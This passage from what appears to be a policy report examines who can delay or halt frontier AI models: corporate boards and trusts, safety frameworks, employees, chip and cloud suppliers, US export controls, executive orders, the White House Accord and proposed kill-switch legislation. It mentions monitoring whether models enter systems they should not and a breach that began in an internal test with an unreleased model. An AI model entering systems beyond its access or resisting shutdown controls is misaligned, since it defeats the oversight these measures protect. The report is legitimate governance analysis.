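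Because Anthropic is under this kind of control, Nasdaq's rules exempt it from having an independent committee to nominate directors, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, on that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Anthropic says the Trust appointed Narasimhan. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will lapse and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

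On paper, OpenAI has the stronger veto, while Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company they oversee, although its founders helped select the first trustees. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well either structure works because companies have to publish so little about it.

### From a test result to a decision

A board can object to a dangerous model only if someone tells it the model is dangerous. Safety frameworks are meant to ensure this, and most work the same way. Staff test each new model for the capabilities the framework lists. If the model has one of them, or staff cannot rule it out, the company must have the required safeguards in place before going ahead, and someone senior decides whether they are good enough.

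A framework can require staff to assess a model in writing before a launch, but much of the assessment depends on their judgement. Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help, and a model breaks into 6 of 10 test systems. Staff have to decide whether the ten systems were protected well enough to count, whether 6 is sufficient, and whether the model would have managed 9 with better tools. They must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. If criminals make 10,000 attempts at misuse and the safeguards stop 99% of them, about 100 will succeed.

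At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates can stop or delay a model. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can step in after that decision.

Accounts differ on who prepares the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which had studied catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Constantin worried that no single team had a full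 view of the risks any more. A shared manager may be enough to prevent that, if she has the time and authority to delay a launch.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before a model at the "High" level is released, and during development as well for a model at the "Critical" level. The first version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause training. Anthropic introduced that version in September 2023 and dropped the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It still commits to delaying a model if it believes both that the risk of catastrophe is serious and that it has a significant lead over its competitors.

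Anthropic said it made the change because its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company alone would struggle to implement some of the safeguards it had promised for stronger models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR, an independent evaluator, had read an early draft and was worried by the loss of fixed thresholds. He warned that danger could then build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

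A promise that a company will abandon under pressure offers little protection, and Anthropic was at least open about abandoning its pledge. But employees, trustees and journalists lost a clear standard to hold the company to when it replaced the pledge with a judgement about who is ahead.

The lead condition is also a poor basis for coordination. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither would have to delay, even if both had adopted the rule and thought the danger serious. OpenAI's 2025 framework has its own competitor clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must announce the adjustment publicly. Neither this clause nor the lead condition commits a company to wait if its rivals wait, which is the promise that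 would help most in an assurance game.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more than the policy does. In a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two statements are consistent if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would hold back its own unsafe models. He did not mention a test for when a model is safe enough, or anyone who could enforce the promise.

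### The board crisis of November 2023

Directors' strongest formal power is to dismiss the chief executive, and OpenAI's board used it in November 2023. The non-profit's board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to do so. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote.

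Brockman resigned the same day. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on 20 November Microsoft said it would hire both men to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

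Microsoft's offer probably mattered as much as the employees' loyalty, because it let 700 people threaten to leave together with less risk to their salaries. Many of them also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and few buyers would have paid that for a company without its staff. The board had the authority to dismiss Altman but needed the people who built OpenAI's models to keep the company running.

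The crisis is weaker evidence about who can stop a model. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review found the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety. Holding back one model for a month would also harm employees far less than losing their chief executive and perhaps their company, so they might well accept it. But if a chief executive ignored an order to halt a release, the directors might have to threaten to dismiss him, knowing that the last dismissal was reversed.

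### What investors can do

Investors have little voting power. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI but cannot appoint a director. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic shares at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, but Anthropic gives its business partners mainly non-voting shares. When Anthropic listed, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale. Anthropic warned all its investors in the prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at their expense.

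Investors can still influence a company that needs more of their money, and a longer delay increases that need. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing and the private sale should add about $105 billion, bringing the total to roughly $237 billion. It has to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within 12 months, so it could probably delay a model for several months without asking investors for money. But its commitments add up to $895.4 billion, nearly four times that total, and it can pay the rest only from future revenue or new funding. A delay long enough to threaten that revenue would give investors and lenders influence over the company again.

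OpenAI may list in 2027. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY joined its boards in July 2026. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors could therefore weaken the Foundation without casting a vote, by offering less for the shares.

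### Employees and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees had great influence in 2023 because almost all of them wanted the same thing. In 2026, some tried to influence governments instead. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number soon passed 1,200.

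The researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. Fortune (2026) described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as one of their central concerns. They wanted the means to slow development later but, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country could slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

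Some of the signatories run the research they were worried about. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, among them. Kaplan signed for Anthropic, along with his co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah. These three are members of Founder LLC and need only one more founder to decide how it votes. They would then control three board seats, but not whether a model is released.

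The companies' leaders sounded sympathetic. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei made his own call for slower development in September. Neither statement committed a company to delaying a particular model, but the letter had not asked for that, so the letter is a poor test of what employees can make their employers do. A promise by the same 1,200 people to stop work on a named model would be a much better test, and they would have more to lose by making it. Many of them are shareholders. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading but may have to wait up to 180 days to sell most of the rest, so they have a reason to care about the share price until then.

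Employees who object in small numbers have much less protection. In autumn 2026, OpenAI parted with three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all publicly called for slower development or warned about safety risks in September. In a letter to the board and the safety committees, they urged OpenAI to suspend work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which cites CNBC. Outsiders cannot check that account without OpenAI's records of who decided on the dismissals and when.

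## How much power do chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers have?

A developer cannot train a frontier model without many specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. The chips come from a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make chips that other companies design. Memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside each processor. Nvidia designs most of the processors, and cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out.

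The table gives the largest supplier's share at each step. The mid-2025 figures for manufacturing, memory and cloud computing come from the market researchers TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy. The figure for processors is Epoch AI's estimate from around the start of 2026. The replacement times are rough estimates.

| Step | Largest supplier and its share | Alternatives | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
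| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | None on the market | About 10 years |
| Contract chip manufacture | TSMC, about 70% | Samsung, Intel | 3 to 5 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 60% | Micron, Samsung | 1 to 3 years |
| AI processors | Nvidia, about 60% | Google, Amazon, AMD | Months to 2 years |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, about 30% | Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Weeks to 2 years |
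| Electricity at one site | The local utility, often 100% | On-site generators, another region | 1 year to several |

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips, so its overall market share understates its position. Its first factory in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to mass production, even though TSMC already knew how to build one. Nvidia is easier to replace. Google, for example, trains its models on processors it designs itself, although it still relies on TSMC to make them. Data centres can be built faster than any other part of the supply chain. xAI said it built its first large one in 122 days, inside an existing factory in Memphis.

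### Could anyone rebuild ASML?

The ten-year figure for ASML goes back to 2021, when Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI in writing and other researchers added comments. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, thought that banning AI hardware would require military threats against former allies. One of the researchers, Carl Shulman, replied that the most advanced chips all come from a single supply chain, which makes them much easier to control than something like metal forging. Yudkowsky partly accepted this but still worried that other countries would copy the chain, perhaps settling for chips one or two generations older.

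They then imagined aliens carrying off ASML's staff. Shulman included the company's many suppliers, because one EUV machine has over 100,000 parts. He guessed that the world would not rebuild the capacity in 2 years but would in 10. Yudkowsky found that reasonable but said he knew little about the subject.

China has since provided a partial test. By 2021 it had spent tens of billions of dollars and won only some of the market for older chips, according to Shulman, who thought a trillion-dollar effort would have much better odds. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made fairly advanced chips for Huawei on older lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to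 the project thought 2030 was more likely.

If they are right, China will have needed about nine years from the date of Shulman's guess. The comparison is loose, because he was thinking of the whole world's engineers and China is working under export controls. But China doesn't have to match ASML to weaken the company's hold, because older machines can produce usable AI chips, though at a higher cost and in smaller numbers. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) described Chinese-made chips as dominating the country's market by August.

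### A supplier that refuses to sell

ASML is the only source of EUV machines, so it could in theory halt the production of new frontier chips by itself. But a sole supplier still has an incentive to sell, however high it scores on the power index.

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied against the Gain AI Act, a bill to give American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia has signed the Accord, but it still has the same incentive to oppose limits on who can buy its chips. Suppliers also own parts of their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, have invested in Anthropic and would damage those investments by cutting it off.

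Cloud companies can cut off a customer quickly when they want to. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with little more than a day's notice. But Parler was a small customer, while a frontier developer can spend billions of dollars a year, and a rival cloud company would be glad to have that business.

Of the chip suppliers, Nvidia has come closest to such a refusal. On 17 November 2026, it said it had stopped shipping its H200 and related chips to China, although the US government had approved the sales. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, but the timing suggests a political one. The government had released new export rules a day earlier, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left his post the previous week amid an investigation into chip smuggling. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling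 AI chips to China despite US approval* adds that the board formed a committee on national security and export controls the same day.

The decision also cost Nvidia little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in the following year. But Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. A supplier with a long queue loses little by turning away one group of buyers. The chips go to other customers instead, so a ban on sales to China may leave the world's total computing power unchanged and speed up developers elsewhere.

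### How a state acts through a supplier

A government can stop a supplier from selling to a customer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad if American technology or software went into making them. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment, so a chip that never enters the United States can still need an American licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. The Dutch government has similar authority over ASML and has never let it ship an EUV machine to China.

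In early December 2026, the main American rules on AI chips were as follows.

1. **Direct sales to China.** BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and similar chips case by case since January 2026, having previously presumed refusal. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. The chips must pass independent tests in the United States, and they incur a 25% tariff on the way through, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, which China may not buy.

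2. **Rented computing.** Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts that amount to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops.

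3. **Sales to third countries.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for approved companies.

4. **Chip factories.** Manufacturers need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government approves or authorises the designer. Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

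The second rule closes a large gap. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips but appeared free to rent them, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips. The rule also lets the government restrict how chips are used after they are sold. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre starts renting installed chips to Chinese companies above the threshold, its operator needs a licence. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

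It is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do this. It used to advise companies that providing computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. A company challenging the rule could cite the bureau's earlier advice and its support for the bill.

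Government agencies don't always agree either. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to introduce its own regulation. WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. President Trump's influence over Nvidia evidently extends beyond licences. He lobbied the company to take Huang back, and Huang returned 11 days after losing the job, although the chair of Nvidia's board had said on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate him.

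Congress may soon limit the president's discretion. Eastland reports that three bills are set to join the annual defence legislation. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* explains that the bills would let Congress block chip licences, require advanced chips to have location tracking, and press allies to stop servicing China's chip-making equipment. A halt to servicing would hurt ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

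### What has reached China

Approved sales started slowly. On 14 July, the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200 chips each. Beijing was keeping around 600,000 more in Hong Kong, withholding permission for them to enter the mainland to help China's own chip makers.

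Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, far fewer than the number reported in Hong Kong. Earlier or unfinished sales might explain part of the gap, or that number could be wrong. ByteDance alone had planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get the H200, according to a report in Cen and colleagues' data. Washington and Beijing could each stop a sale, and Beijing seems to have stopped more of them in 2026.

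American checks on buyers were weak in at least some cases. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* recounts that the New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. Company records connected New Matrix's owners to an investment firm under American restrictions.

Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there illegally, but maintained that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Two days later, senators questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore,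 and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied any role in critical vetting procedures (Schifrin, 2026, *'Willful blindness'*). That may not protect the company, because export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

China probably gains more advanced computing power from renting than from smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* notes that the effect of the new rules will depend on how thoroughly the United States enforces them. Perfect enforcement would remove up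 to 40% of the computing power forecast for China.

Huang's main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. The argument is serious, but Beijing was already protecting that market by keeping the H200 out. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium and has suspended, but not repealed, its ban on gallium exports to the United States.

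### Electricity

A utility has less freedom than Nvidia to choose its customers. American utilities generally have to serve everyone in their area on equal terms. Their regulators oversee prices and reliability, and neither the utilities nor the regulators are responsible for judging whether an AI model is safe.

States can still limit how fast data centres grow. Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra, paused new data-centre connections in August 2026, with exemptions. The 100,000 GPUs behind Astra would draw about 200 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each including cooling. A developer that already has a connection of that size can keep training during a pause, while a newcomer without an exemption has to wait, build in another state or generate its own power. Whoever grants exemptions influences which projects can grow, so a pause meant to protect the grid could favour particular developers.

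Texas also has a more direct form of control. Under a 2025 state law, new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more must be able to cut their consumption during a grid emergency. A state can therefore require data centres to install shutoff equipment in advance. Using that equipment to stop a dangerous training run would require a different law and someone who could tell the grid operator what the computers were doing.

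### How long a limit on chips would last

A limit on chips weakens over time because developers learn to get the same capability from less computing power. Published estimates of how quickly this happens differ widely. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computing power needed for a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Dario Amodei's January 2025 estimate of a fourfold gain each year implies a halving every 6 months.

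If the computing power needed halves every *h* months, a developer that loses a share *s* of its computing power can make up for the loss in *h* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months. The table applies this formula to a 40% cut, the most the new rules could achieve under the Institute for Progress's forecast, and to a 90% cut.

| Need halves every | Time to offset a 40% cut | Time to offset a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
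| 6 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 27 months |
| 16 months | 12 months | 53 months |

A developer with few chips may need longer than these times. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in very large training runs. Rivals with more chips can also use most of the same improvements, so a restricted developer can reach today's frontier and still be behind. Chip controls are therefore better at preserving one side's lead than at permanently preventing others from developing a dangerous capability.

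Open-weight models shorten the delay further. If the best of them trail the best closed models by four months, as Epoch estimates, a country that would need 12 months to catch up by training its own models can download a comparable one after four. But the four-month lag could grow if controls held back the Chinese companies that publish many of these models.

Chip controls are least effective against models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million GPU-hours. The 750 chips that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence could repeat that run in about five months, or run more than 90 copies of the finished model at once, with eight H200 chips for each. A company could rent that many chips from each of several data centres as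 long as the centres were not linked, and separate copies can run without a link.

The November rule also removed the American export control on model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Restoring the control would not bring back any copies of weights that had already left the country.

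## What can the United States government and the states decide?

No American authority licenses AI models. The Commerce Department can block chip exports, but no federal agency has a general power to approve or forbid the release of a model. Federal officials therefore rely mostly on requests and agreements that companies can legally decline. States have a little binding power. California already has a law with fines for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

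The president may have more binding power than he uses. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to require developers to report large training runs and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. No president has tried to delay a model's release under the Act, so nobody knows whether the courts would allow it. An executive order is also a weak basis for an agreement meant to last for years, because the next president can revoke it alone.

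### Government review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that lets developers show new models to the government before release. Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* describes the main steps.

1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security create a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems.

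2. They set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) explains. If officials find something alarming on day 20, they can warn the company and ask it to wait, but the company can still go ahead. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also notes that the government gets access without a veto.

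The review might not delay a release, because it can run while the company finishes its own tests. Its clearest benefit is to people who defend software against attacks. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and 30 days with a model that is good at hacking would give the clearinghouse a head start on criminals.

CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, was already testing models before the order. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-release reviews. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT (2026). CAISI might therefore not examine whether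 a model is likely to mislead voters or displace workers.

A bad test result has no automatic consequence. CAISI can suggest fixes to the developer and brief other agencies, but it isn't a regulator. A developer might still delay, since releasing a model after a government warning would look terrible if the model later caused a disaster. The warning would probably most influence a company that was already unsure about releasing its model.

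These reviews do less for coordination than they could. The NSA's benchmark is classified and the developers' agreements protect their information, so a rival would not normally see the results it would need in an assurance game. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in 2025, but it needed no agreement to test them because anyone can download them.

### The Accord and its deadlines

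The White House Accord goes further than the June order because it covers how companies control their models during training as well as before release. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it gets into computer systems it should not enter.

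2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.

3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.

4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

The fourth layer depends on how independent the directors are. An auditor's report would probably have less effect at Meta and SpaceX, whose chief executives control board elections, than at OpenAI, whose safety committee can halt a release.

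The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, gives these milestones.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
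| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

A company that misses a deadline breaks no law and pays no fine, because the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The most likely consequences are bad publicity and a difficult conversation with the White House, which also controls export licences and federal contracts. Those consequences could matter more to Nvidia than to a developer with few government sales. A company that falsely claimed to have met a milestone might break the law by misleading investors or customers.

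A company can also easily meet the dates without changing much. It can hire an auditor on 30 December and give it little access, and the board committee can meet once. A stricter milestone would require the auditor to finish a first assessment by a set date, or the company to publish the findings.

Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. Biden obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed checklist, using only what each had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. Companies may do more than they disclose, especially on security, so these scores probably understate compliance. But rivals have to rely on the same public evidence when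 they decide whether to trust a promise.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the Accord is one of the few places where most of the leading American developers could discuss a common delay. Such meetings carry legal risk, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026; see the section on courts).

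Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The Force's four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, a day after the last Accord milestones.

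The Force can coordinate and recommend, but its announcement gave it no new power over developers. Its influence comes from its members, who run agencies with their own powers, so it is more than an ordinary advisory panel. However, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance has said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

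### The government as a customer

A government can also set conditions when it buys AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

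On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said the agreement contained similar limits, although critics doubted that its wording was as strict.

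Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March. But an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a separate designation, and in September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model.

The contract was small for Anthropic, with a $200 million ceiling equal to about 0.15% of the cash and short-term investments the company held in September 2026. The designation was a bigger threat because it could also stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic still chose to lose the customer rather than drop the two limits, and it later completed a record stock market listing.

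The Pentagon case shows how a large buyer can make it harder for developers to keep a shared limit. If one developer refuses a use on ethical grounds and another accepts the contract, the first loses the business and the use may go ahead anyway. A buyer that required the same safety tests of every bidder would have the opposite effect, because no bidder could gain by skipping them. The case doesn't show whether the Pentagon could use the same pressure to obtain a delay, because it was asking for fewer restrictions.

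### Congress after the November elections

Congress could create the power to stop a model but has not done so. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Starting in January, they will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats can use their majorities to investigate, but they cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Democrats would then need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In veto-player theory, the elections replaced the leaders of two veto players, the House and the Senate, but left the president in place.

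Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia, and Democrats have said they will look at how companies disclose safety incidents. Subpoenaed emails could show who caused a delay. Democrats haven't decided who would lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, left open the possibility of a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

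Two House bills from July 2026 would give the federal government binding power over frontier developers. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, which could make the bill stronger but less likely to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

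The AI Kill Switch Act would go much further. It would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

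Those conditions leave a large gap. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which came days before the bill and began in an internal test with an unreleased model. A newly released model would also be exempt until it had earned high revenue for a year, unless regulators counted it as part of an older system.

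Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced the bill with a Republican colleague, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when bills that have not passed lapse and must be reintroduced. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has also called for federal power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so the idea has some support outside the safety movement.

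### Attempts to override state law

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. AI companies have pressed Congress to do this, and the administration has tried to do part of it without Congress. The main attempts so far have had different outcomes.

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
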